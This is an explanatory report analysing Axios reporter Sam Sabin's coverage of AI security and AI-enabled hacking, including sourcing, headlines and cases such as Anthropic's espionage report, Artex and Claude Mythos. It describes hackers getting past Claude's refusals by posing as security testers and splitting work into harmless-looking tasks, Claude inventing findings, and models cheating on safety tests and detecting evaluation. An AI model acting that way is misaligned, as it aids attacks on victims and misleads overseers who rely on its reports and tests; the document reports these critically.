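# Sam Sabin's reporting on AI security and AI-enabled hacking at Axios

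## Who is Sam Sabin, and how are the stories put together?

Sam Sabin is the cybersecurity reporter at Axios, a US news website known for short, bulleted articles and newsletters on single industries. She writes its weekly *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter as well as stories for the site. She covers breaches, hacking groups, the security industry and federal policy. Much of her reporting is now about AI, including criminals and spies who use it, models that find flaws in software, and officials who have to plan for both.

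Sabin began as an intern at CNBC's San Francisco bureau in the summer it opened, according to her speaker biography on a website of the software company Splunk. She graduated from UNC-Chapel Hill in 2016, reported on Washington start-ups for DC Inno, and then spent three years at Morning Consult, mostly covering technology policy. Roush reported in *Axios hires Politico’s Sabin to cover cybersecurity* (2022) that she joined Politico in early 2021 and wrote its daily cybersecurity newsletter until Axios hired her in July 2022. Her degree is in business journalism and political science, so she came to cover hacking through business and policy rather than computing.

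Axios hired Sabin to revive *Codebook*, a dormant newsletter. Zach Dorfman of the Aspen Institute wrote it before her, and his Axios page lists no edition after March 3, 2021. Sabin's first edition went out on August 16, 2022, and the newsletter then appeared on Tuesdays and Fridays. In that edition, Sabin (2022) complained that cyber news is "littered with technical language and insider jargon" and asked readers to call her out if she slipped into it. She wanted to reach everyone, "including the not-so-tech-savvy".

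On March 4, 2025, *Codebook* became the weekly *Future of Cybersecurity*, with a different intended reader. Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, addressed executives learning to fend off hackers, federal officials trying to help them, and curious people in between. She called the new version "tailored more specifically to you, the smart professional" and put AI-driven threats among its main subjects. These readers buy security products or write the rules for them, which matters for the discussion of sources below. Sabin doesn't write every edition. Her editors produced the February 21, 2025, edition, Axios' *Codebook* (2025), while she was on vacation.

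### Terms that recur in the stories

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an attacker in. An exploit is the working code or method that takes advantage of it. Software can contain a vulnerability for years before anybody has a reliable way to use it, so a count of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the number of break-ins. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and therefore hasn't fixed. In red-teaming, companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weak points.

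Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time. People mostly use them through the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, which Axios often calls "open-source," and the developer has no such control over a downloaded copy. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called removing the safeguards from such a model "trivial" in the July 28, 2026, edition of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

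An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and takes many steps by itself toward a goal. While a chatbot can explain how to scan a network, an agent can run the scan, read the result, pick a likely flaw, try an exploit and change its approach if the exploit fails. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) emphasized this ability to chain the stages of an operation together. Agents also worry the companies that use them for ordinary work, because they hold logins and can misuse them. Sabin wrote in *Future of Cybersecurity* in May 2025 that companies now have to manage agents like employees.

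In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI for some of the work, such as writing the emails that trick employees into giving up passwords. In an autonomous attack, AI carries out the whole attack with little or no human direction. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) described the second kind in December 2025 as a once-distant prospect that "now looks unavoidable", and by July 2026 Axios was reporting a case in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Headlines are often too loosely worded to show which kind is meant, so readers need to check how much of the work a person did. The July 14 edition of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), for example, used "AI-powered cybercrime" in the headline and "AI-assisted attacks" two sentences later.

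### The house style

Axios calls its writing style Smart Brevity and sells the method to other organizations through a business called Axios HQ. Axios HQ's *Smart Brevity 101* tells writers to put the most important detail in one sentence at the top, then explain why the reader should care. Headlines should stay under 60 characters, and paragraphs should be short, with bullets and bold type for people who scan.

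The bold phrases that open the paragraphs label what follows. Axios HQ's *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension* defines several of them: "Why it matters" gives readers the context to see how the news affects them, "The big picture" points to a broad trend, "Between the lines" offers analysis, and "Yes, but" adds a qualification or counterpoint. "Threat level" and "Reality check" aren't on that list of favourites, but their use in the security newsletter is fairly clear. Sabin describes the danger under "Why it matters" and "Threat level", and its limits under "Yes, but" and "Reality check".

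A story in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) about the November 3, 2026, midterm elections shows the pattern most clearly. Under "Why it matters", the story warns that AI tools could make it easier to uncover vulnerabilities, launch attacks and spread disinformation. Directly below, under "Reality check", it adds that a security flaw does not by itself let hackers change a result, and that nearly all US elections keep paper records.

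The labels don't reliably signal reassurance. "Yes, but" introduces a point against whatever came just before it. Further down in the election story, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promised states free help, and the "Yes, but" that followed was an Arizona official's complaint that the agency had too few staff. In the July 28 edition, the "Reality check" in an item on the people who test AI models for danger adds to the alarm by reporting that models have begun to cheat on the tests and to detect when someone is evaluating them.

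Axios promised its audience in 2021 that it would never have an opinion section (Nieman Lab, *Axios promises we will never have an opinion section*, 2021). Sabin's views occasionally appear in a "thought bubble" or a joking aside, but readers mostly have to infer them from what she chooses to cover, what goes into the headline and what she files under the limiting labels.

### One story from top to bottom

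On October 13, 2026, Axios published an exclusive by Sabin about AI software on the public internet. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet to see which machines respond, had counted the systems running AI-related products. Sabin reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) that the number rose 63%, from roughly 164,000 in October 2025 to nearly 268,000 in July 2026. In her first sentence, she gives the percentage and says that Censys shared the data "first with Axios".

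Under "Why it matters," she wrote that the AI boom is creating a layer of software that companies will have to inventory, patch and secure. Under "Threat level," she explained that attackers would care because many of these tools connect to sensitive corporate data. She gave the two totals under "The big picture," where she also noted that the count covered 44 products. Under "Between the lines," she cited Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, who said companies were already losing track of their software before employees started building their own AI applications.

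Under "Zoom in," the story reported that the most common product was n8n, which links AI agents to other services. Censys found nearly 114,000 n8n systems facing the internet, and roughly 77,000 of them ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. It also found more than 54,000 exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines.

Under "Yes, but", the next-to-last of the story's main labels, Sabin wrote that the findings do not establish that anyone could exploit these systems. To get in, an attacker needs a reachable system that runs flawed software and an exploit that works against that particular set-up. Censys measured whether systems were reachable and, for some products, whether the version was flawed, but it did not try to break in. Sabin stated this limit correctly, though a reader who stopped after the headline and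 the first two labels would have missed it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, covered the same data and gave the exact counts, 164,088 and 267,915. Pogorelec contrasted them with slower change elsewhere in the scans, where the number of exposed industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities, grew about 4% in two and a half years. Pogorelec also reported 85,478 OpenClaw panels on April 7, well above Sabin's figure. If the two counts are comparable, exposure of OpenClaw had been falling, which the Axios story doesn't mention.

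The exclusive was also modest. In its *State of the Internet 2026 preview* (2026), which was on its own site by late August, Censys had already reported a rise of more than 60% in nine months, with higher counts (about 183,000 to 294,000) and 43 tools. Censys' public release of the full report (2026) is dated October 14, so Axios had the new figures a day early. Sabin's link to the report carries a Censys tracking code that lists Axios as the visitor's source and "pr" as the medium. She quoted only Durumeric and Emily Austin, a Censys researcher who co-wrote the report. Censys sells software that finds what a company has exposed to the internet, and Austin's closing advice was to review, update and secure such systems regularly.

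### Where the material comes from

Sabin's stories regularly draw on early access of this sort. The lead story in Axios' *Codebook* (2025) on January 14, 2025, relied on documents "shared exclusively with Axios" about a plan for reporting AI security threats. In November 2026 Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, gave Axios its figures on North Korean theft. Sabin's stories also draw on AI companies' own disclosures. A February 25, 2026 headline on Sabin's Axios author page, about Chinese police who tried to use ChatGPT to discredit Japan's prime minister, ends with "OpenAI says". In a case like that, the company holds the account records, so outsiders can check little.

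Many of the lead stories are based on interviews with executives. In April 2025, Sabin (2025) began a "monthly-ish" series in *Future of Cybersecurity* by interviewing Bipul Sinha, chief executive of the data security company Rubrik, who predicted that the first trillion-dollar cybersecurity company would emerge within five years. On February 10, 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) led with a warning from the head of the security company SentinelOne that hackers would soon target the AI models inside self-driving cars and robots.

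Readers also write in, and many of them work for companies that sell security. The first prediction in Axios' *What cyberland could see in 2025* (2025) came from Dror Liwer, co-founder of the security start-up Coro, who expected AI-driven password theft to make traditional staff training obsolete. Less than three weeks later, in a January 21 story in Axios' *Codebook* (2025) about what the cyber world wanted from President Trump, Liwer asked for a tax credit for small businesses that buy cybersecurity tools. A year later, Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that the "vast majority" of readers' predictions were about AI, and the first one she printed came from the chief executive of the security company Arctic Wolf.

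The lead story of July 28, 2026, about the Hugging Face break-in, quotes or paraphrases seven named people.

| Person | Position | Group | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Rubin | Founder and CEO, Illumio | Vendor | The big picture |
| Chris Krebs | CISA director in the first Trump administration | Former official | The big picture |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | Other | Yes, but |
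| Rob T. Lee | Chief AI officer, SANS Institute | Other | Threat level |
| Alexander Leslie | Senior adviser, Recorded Future | Vendor | Threat level |
| Andrew Jones | Co-founder and chief product officer, Adaptive Security | Vendor | Reality check |
| Frank Teruel | Chief operating officer, Arkose Labs | Vendor | Between the lines |

That makes four vendors, one former official and two people whose organizations also have something to sell. SANS offers security courses, and OpenAI sells the models. Brockman's words came from an interview with Fortune, and two other claims came from unnamed people who had spoken to Reuters and Bloomberg. The story quotes no academics and nobody from Hugging Face.

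Former officials can also work in the security industry. In Axios' *Federal focus on cyber crime is a step in the right direction* (2026), an item about a San Francisco event where Sabin conducted the interview, the headline calls Cynthia Kaiser a former FBI official. The photo caption gives her current job as senior vice president at the security company Halcyon's ransomware research center.

One story is a small sample, and the mix of sources changes with the subject. The November 3 election story quotes Arizona's election security chief, a spokesperson for state officials, CISA and the head of a nonprofit, but no vendors. Stories about AI and hacking rely more on companies because companies hold much of the evidence. Censys, for example, can scan the whole internet. Troy Bettencourt, who runs the Palo Alto Networks team that clients call after a break-in, told Axios in November that demand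 had climbed by double digits in six weeks. Readers quickly learn from people like these what is new, what worries defenders and what they would do about it, but it is much harder to learn how common the attacks are, how much the AI contributed, or whether anyone without a product to sell has checked the claims.

These companies earn more when executives are worried, and executives are the readers Sabin named first in 2025. Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025) includes a "Reality check" that start-ups selling AI security tools "have an interest in hyping potential threats". Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* calls a warning from the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks "partly a sales pitch" but argues that it deserved attention anyway. Neither the Censys story nor the lead of July 28 includes such a caveat, so readers can infer the commercial interest only from the job titles.

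## What has Sabin reported about spies and criminals who use AI?

Sabin had little confirmed criminal use of AI to write about in 2023, so she mostly covered what researchers could get chatbots to do. On August 8, she led *Codebook* with IBM research in which a researcher told several chatbots that they were playing a game with its own rules. Some of them wrote malicious code or told users that a scam email about a tax refund was normal. She added that a hacker would have to tamper with a particular chatbot and then get the public to use it, which "would be quite the feat."

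That October, Sabin reported on an experiment in which IBM sent phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up a password, to about 1,600 employees of a health care company. Half received an email written by IBM's specialists, and half received one written by ChatGPT. The human version fooled 14% of its targets and the ChatGPT version 11%. Her article ran under the headline "ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good", although the human version had done better. The difference in writing time was more telling, since IBM's team needed five minutes to produce the email with ChatGPT and usually spends about 16 hours writing one. She concluded that ChatGPT would probably speed up experienced hackers rather than give beginners new skills, and versions of that judgement recur in the newsletter for the next three years.

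Her lead story of December 12, 2023, had weaker evidence. Axios' *How holiday scammers could get help from AI* (2023) opens by stating as fact that scammers are using chatbots to perfect their messages. Near the end, it quotes Bryon Hundley of a retail industry security group, who told Axios, "We're just speculating right now," because nobody could tell whether ChatGPT had written a given email. Many later statistics on AI-written scams have the same problem.

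Better evidence came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI described how state-backed hackers had been using AI models. Sabin's story, Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* (2024), reported that Russian military hackers had researched satellite and radar technology, North Koreans had drafted phishing emails to academics, and Iranians had looked up how to disable antivirus software. Two Chinese groups had used the models to support work on hacking tools and to write believable messages. Sabin wrote that an "AI-enabled cyber war probably won't be here anytime soon."

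According to the subtitle of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work. Sabin left out this finding, the one that most played down the threat. She did report that the companies had seen no "AI-enabled cyberattacks", but she defined those as attacks that a model carries out on its own. Microsoft had instead said that it hadn't yet observed "particularly novel or unique" AI-enabled techniques. By 2026 Sabin was using "AI-enabled" for any hacking with substantial help from AI, so her 2024 and 2026 statements aren't directly comparable.

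Sabin's lead story on October 29, 2024, was about fraud with deepfakes, which are faked audio or video of real people. Sabin framed it as a business story about investors who expected every large company to need detection tools. The chief executive of Pindrop, which sells such a tool, said the company was seeing one deepfake a day per customer, up from one a month across all its customers a year earlier. Pindrop had released its audio detector that February, so some of the increase may be due to better detection. The only academic source was a Utah Valley University survey of 244 people, 56% of whom took a deepfake video for a real one. The survey is evidence that deepfakes could fool people, but it didn't measure how often criminals tried them.

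### A forecast with a deadline

The tone had changed by October 25, 2025, when Sabin (2025) told readers of *AM Deep Dive*, a special newsletter, that US companies faced "a ticking time bomb" and that hackers were on the verge of fully automated attacks. Phil Venables, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures and former security chief of Google Cloud, expected state hackers to automate everything from spotting vulnerabilities to launching customized attacks. He was sure this would happen but didn't know whether it would take three, six or twelve months.

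The country-by-country account in the same newsletter was much tamer. Sandra Joyce of Google said Chinese hackers were using AI as "a buddy" in their influence operations and other schemes, while Russians were experimenting with AI-powered malware against Ukrainian targets. North Koreans were using live deepfake video in job interviews, in a long-running scheme to get hired at US companies under stolen identities. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks said hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had made malicious PDFs with generative AI. These uses were a real advance on the chatbot queries of early 2024, particularly the live video, but none was an automated break-in.

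Sabin cited a Microsoft finding that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for emails written without AI. IBM's 2023 rates were 11% and 14%, but the difference doesn't show that the models improved over the next two years, because IBM compared two emails within a single company and Sabin didn't explain how Microsoft arrived at its rates. She also cited a survey by Deep Instinct, a company that sells AI-powered security, in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organizations said they had faced an AI-powered attack. Hundley's earlier objection applies to this survey too, since it isn't obvious how respondents would know that an attack used AI.

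### The Anthropic espionage report

On November 13, 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

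Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and by splitting the operation into small jobs that each looked harmless. They chose the targets themselves. Claude then scanned the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operation mostly used ordinary open-source security tools.

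People stayed in charge of the important steps. They approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests and patterns of activity, and it published no formula. The share depends heavily on what one counts, since the people in the example spent very little time on the work but made every decision to go further. Anthropic also wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The company called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks."

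Axios described the campaign in three different ways over the next five weeks. On November 16, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* attributed the claim of a first "fully automated cyberattack" to Anthropic. Anthropic had actually described an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The story omits the approval steps and the invented results. It opens with Chinese spies tampering with a US water system in "just a few clicks" and calls this future "no longer hypothetical", but Anthropic had listed no water utility among the targets. The piece has no visible byline, so the wording can't be attributed to Sabin.

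The Axios piece omits Anthropic's doubts about full autonomy, which Fortune (2025) had reported two days earlier. The campaign does come fairly close to the piece's definition of a fully autonomous attack, in which agents run an entire operation "with minimal human input". But few readers would call an attack "fully automated" if a person signed off on each escalation.

By November 18, the wording was milder. Axios' *Fortune 500 scrambles after Anthropic's warning of automated cyberattacks* (2025) said the hackers had automated "parts of their espionage campaigns". But it also described executives as "panicked" and restated the share of tactical work as "up to 90% of the workload".

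In the December 16 edition of *Future of Cybersecurity*, Axios effectively reversed its November 16 claim. Under "Reality check", it wrote that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach" and that this was true even of the Anthropic case, because the hackers had to trick Claude first. Axios didn't mention that it had described the case differently a month before. The web version, *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025), links to the November 16 story under "Go deeper".

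### What the critics said

China rejected Anthropic's accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* has the most useful collection of views. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept. She argued that people had to correct Claude's errors and that existing scripts could have produced similar efficiencies, so she saw "advanced automation" rather than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia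 and NYU, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial but thought that critics who stopped there had missed the significance of an AI now coordinating the steps, with people assisting it.

These critics mostly accepted that something significant had happened. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, saw "a real speed and scale benefit" for hackers who care more about hitting many targets than about staying hidden. The dispute was over how much Claude had contributed, and outsiders had little evidence to judge this because only Anthropic held the account records and it had not named the victims.

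Little of this reached Axios readers. The November 16 story quotes a senator, a security company's chief executive and two former heads of CISA, none of whom questions the report. The newsletter's December 16 edition corrects the claim of full autonomy, the most important point, about a month late and without citing any critic. The December 23 edition repeats the 80 to 90% figure as something Anthropic had "documented", and Sabin's readers never learned that specialists disputed it.

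### Cheaper hackers, and perhaps new ones

In the December 23 edition, Axios also wrote that AI "didn't create new hackers" that year but "made existing ones faster, cheaper and harder to stop." The evidence ranged from North Korean job fraud and Russian malware to criminals who impersonated executives or relatives with cloned voices and faces. The newsletter noted that every case still needed a human operator. This is a sober assessment, close to what Sabin had written about phishing in 2023. But the next sentence says that the barrier to launching an attack "has already fallen dramatically", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim because a lower barrier would be expected to produce some new hackers.

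Almost all of one February 2026 edition of the newsletter was about what a catastrophic AI-enabled attack would look like. Axios asked seven former officials and security experts. Leon Panetta, the former defense secretary, compared the possible damage to "several nuclear bombs". Former CISA director Jen Easterly instead expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale was coming, in "maybe one year, five years".

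Meanwhile, the evidence on ordinary crime was getting more concrete. On June 23, Axios reported that the security company Huntress had found a 1,380% rise in a type of phishing that gets around the usual identity checks, comparing the first four months of 2026 with the second half of 2025. Huntress linked much of the rise to subscription services that rent out phishing kits and AI tools to other criminals. It found no two identical messages across hundreds of incidents, which is at least indirect evidence of machine writing. Hundley had lacked such evidence in 2023.

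The July 14 edition described a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer. In such attacks, criminals typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Axios reported that a single hacker had AI agents write the exploit code, steal the data and negotiate with the victim, and that one agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the company that uncovered the attack, said someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially do the same.

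Aaron Walton, an analyst at the rival company Expel, was less impressed. He said the AI may have invented the bitcoin address in the ransom demand, and the attacker hadn't encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. Ransomware is unlikely to be profitable if the attacker can't collect the money or return the files, so JadePuffer shows that agents can do most of the technical work but is weak evidence that a beginner could make a living from it. Walton also qualified the edition's point that open-weight models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services. He said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require more expertise and computing power. To its credit, the newsletter printed both objections, and it closed the item with another expert's advice not to panic.

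### Artex and Cairn

By November 2026, hackers no longer had to build such a system. Artex and Cairn are free, open-source programs that coordinate AI agents for a break-in. The user supplies a target and an objective, and the agents share what they find as they work. Security testers use such tools legitimately. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted Artex within weeks of its release in July.

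*How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* (Sabin, 2026) introduced the tool to readers on November 6. The security company CrowdStrike had found a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, using it with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a commercial AI model against government agencies and telecom companies. Sabin opened the story with "Refrigerator hacks", crypto heists worth $6.3 billion and the Vapor Panda campaign. Only the last involved documented use of AI for hacking. Sabin acknowledged that no clear evidence tied AI to the attacks on refrigeration at European grocery stores, and in the crypto case the automation probably came afterwards, when North Korean hackers moved the stolen money. The examples suit a story about state hackers, but under a headline about AI they make AI's role look larger than it was.

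Sabin's November 18 follow-up, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026), gathered the reports that companies and the FBI had published in the preceding weeks. The main figures in the two stories measure rather different things.

| Reported by | Tool | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Artex | More than 200 organizations in 14 countries in 11 days | Targets |
| FBI | Artex | Less than three hours from first targeting to privileged access | Speed of some intrusions |
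| Palo Alto Networks | Cairn | 25 operations against at least 19 organizations, August to September | Operations |
| Google | Cairn | An intrusion into the US aerospace sector | A single case |

None of these figures is a total of successful break-ins. The Hacker News reported that the hackers behind the largest figure planted malware at nine of the 200-odd organizations, a detail missing from Sabin's two stories. Nine in 11 days is a serious result for one group, particularly as the targets included foreign ministries, but it gives a different impression from 200. The wider coverage may also count some attacks twice. Microsoft reported the same three-hour interval for Artex attacks by another Chinese group in October, and the FBI may have been referring to those attacks.

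The word "terrifying" in the headline is hard to reconcile with Sabin's first sentence under "Why it matters", which says that AI-enabled hacking "is still in its infancy". Arguably, the speed of the rise is the frightening part, and the story gives some support for that. John Hultquist of Google told her that companies that investigate break-ins were turning clients away for lack of staff. The paragraph labelled "Reality check" lists recent outages at Microsoft, United Airlines and others, along with a malware infection on 178 websites that apparently had nothing to do with AI, but it doesn't moderate the headline. The story does that only much later, when Hultquist says that AI hacking tools make a lot of noise and may therefore be easier to detect.

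### Speed and scale, or something new?

Sabin's sources have said since 2023 that AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous. Many of them sell security products, but government agencies with their own information about the incidents have reached the same conclusion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in its 2026 annual review that AI could accelerate existing tactics, and Sabin included the warning in her November 6 story. In early December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools like Artex and Cairn. According to The Hacker News's summary of the alert, attackers were using the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities, only faster and against more organizations at once. CISA gave no count and didn't distinguish attempts from break-ins.

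On November 13 the FBI warned about Artex alone, and on December 5 it extended the warning to the whole class of tools and added law enforcement to the list of targeted sectors. The attackers' software automated the steps from scouting to data theft, but people still directed the campaigns.

The claim holds up well as a description of technique, but it offers less reassurance. Google described a China-linked group that gained deep access to a network in as little as 15 minutes. A security team that needs an hour to read an alert will lose to an attack that fast, even if the method is old. The trade-off that Uren described in 2025 also matters here. Hultquist pointed out that noisy attacks can still work for criminals who only need to grab something valuable before anyone reacts.

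Some of the methods are new as well. Amazon found hackers using Artex to steal access to AI models and then using that access to run further attacks, so the victim pays for the next break-in. Live deepfake video in job interviews is also a new tactic, not just a faster way to forge a résumé. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to impersonate recruiters and analyze what they had stolen.

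The idea that AI helps only people who can already hack is the part of the claim that has held up worst. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that the urgent problem is existing methods becoming faster and cheaper, but adds "more accessible". JadePuffer and the free tools also suggest that hacking is becoming more accessible, though nobody in Sabin's stories has yet counted how many beginners have succeeded.

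The twelve months in Venables's prediction ended on October 25, 2026. Attackers had been using Artex since at least August, and it did much of what he had predicted, from finding weaknesses to carrying out the attack. On a strict reading, his prediction was early, because in the campaigns documented by December 5, people still picked the targets and supervised the runs, much as the Chinese operators of Claude had done a year before.

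## What has Sabin reported about AI models that find flaws and AI agents that break in?

Outsiders could rarely check how much AI had contributed to a crime. AI's hacking skills are easier to judge in contests and laboratory tests, because the organizers set the problems and can count how many a model solves. Much of Axios' early reporting on these skills came from two conferences held in Las Vegas each August, DEF CON for hackers and Black Hat for the security industry.

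### From the hacker conferences

In August 2023, DEF CON let the public attack chatbots, with support from the White House and the companies that built them. According to Axios' *Thousands of hackers are throwing the world's cyber arsenal at AI models* (2023), the organizers expected about 3,500 people, who would each get 50 minutes at one of 156 terminals with a randomly assigned model. Much of the contest focused on flaws that arise naturally in the models rather than ways of tricking them. The story has no visible byline, but it ends by inviting readers to sign up for Sabin's *Codebook*.

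The organizers held back the results because they feared exposing private data or unfixed flaws, so Axios could describe only the set-up. KVCR News' *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) reported that more than 2,000 people attended and described a student who got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the event also showed how hard it is to red-team AI. But the event tested people's attacks on the models and did not measure how well the models could hack.

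Keane Lucas, who red-teams for Anthropic, entered Claude in student hacking contests, and the company gave Axios an early look at the results. In these "capture the flag" events, players solve puzzles such as breaking into a practice system or decrypting a file. Axios reported on August 5, 2025, that Claude had finished in the top 3% of PicoCTF, a contest for school and college students, and had solved 11 of 20 challenges in another contest within ten minutes. Claude got lost when an animation of swimming fish filled the screen, which a person could have stopped with one keystroke.

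Axios also said that AI agents were reaching "near-expert levels" of offensive work, but a student contest is not enough evidence for that claim. The best comparison with people came from a competition called Hack the Box, where five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges and none solved the last one. About 12% of the human teams solved all 20. Still, AI use soon became common. In January 2026, Axios quoted a government researcher who said that nearly every team in DEF CON's own 2025 capture-the-flag contest had used AI.

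DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which asked teams to build software that could find and fix flaws in open-source code by itself. Sabin reported in an Axios special edition on August 8, 2025, that the seven finalists found 77% of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted, and patched 61%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% of the known flaws.

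The finalists also found 18 real vulnerabilities, a more persuasive result because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the federal health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, presented the tools as protection for hospitals. Sabin cautioned, under the label "Yes, but," that somebody had to adopt them first. The sponsors evidently shared this concern, since they set aside $1.4 million in prizes for teams that could show infrastructure operators were using their software.

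Sabin summarized the 2025 conferences in the August 12 edition, describing an industry divided into two camps. Optimists told Axios that criminals lacked the money and computing power to build serious AI tools, while pessimists thought criminals were already building them from open-weight models. Sabin argued that the two camps mainly disagreed over how far the models would advance in the next year. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, expected attackers to invent new methods for each target, so that "everybody becomes patient zero." The attacks Sabin has covered since have instead mostly relied on familiar methods.

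### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that the model had found flaws, some decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, called it "extremely autonomous." The story has no visible byline. Axios' *AI+* (2026), a newsletter signed by two of Sabin's colleagues, reran it the next day without crediting her, so neither its claims nor its wording can safely be attributed to her.

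Its most striking number was 83.1%, the share of cases in which the model reproduced a vulnerability and built an exploit for it on the first attempt. Axios didn't explain what the cases were, but the figure appears to be the model's score on CyberGym, a standard test made from 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that in CyberGym the model gets a description of each flaw and must write code that makes the program crash. A high score is impressive, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker who starts with no information could take over a computer.

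Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), was more careful than Axios on several points. Axios wrote that the model had combined flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, in a way that would give a hacker complete control of any Linux machine. Anthropic specified that the attacker would first need ordinary user access. Anthropic also reported, as Axios did not, that the Linux flaws had been patched, along with a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Graham's "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" was an estimate of what the model could find, while Anthropic reported "thousands" found so far.

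Axios and Anthropic also gave different figures for access. Axios reported that more than 40 organizations would get the model and that 11 of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were partners in a defensive program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic listed more than 40 organizations in addition to those partners, for a total of more than 50. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

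Graham expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. Under "Reality check", Axios then made an unusual admission, writing that Mythos "was widely hyped after Axios and others reported on its frightening capabilities." Axios added in the same sentence that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release. This corrects the impression that the company had pulled a finished product, but does not revise the claims about the model's abilities.

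Sabin's April 21 edition had a calmer tone. By then OpenAI had begun offering its own hacking-focused model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted partners. Early users told Axios that the two models worked faster and at greater scale, and more often turned a vulnerability into a working exploit, but didn't hack in entirely new ways. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, said the models could link several flaws into one attack but worked best alongside experienced red-teamers.

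The most alarming quotation came from Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, who hadn't used Mythos. He said that if attackers move at machine speed and defenders at human speed, "it's game over." Axios later added a correction saying that his analysis drew on conversations with industry peers rather than his own experience with the model. The correction is clear, but his remarks still come first under "Threat level", in a story introduced as the views of early users. The story disclosed that two of the companies with hands-on experience, Semgrep and Socket, had grants from OpenAI.

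### Was Mythos overhyped?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks into an index that mostly measures how well models build exploits. It reported on June 11 that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Some skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview and had been released without causing a catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, they were relying partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The version that Glasswing members received was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, so those tests couldn't show which was better.

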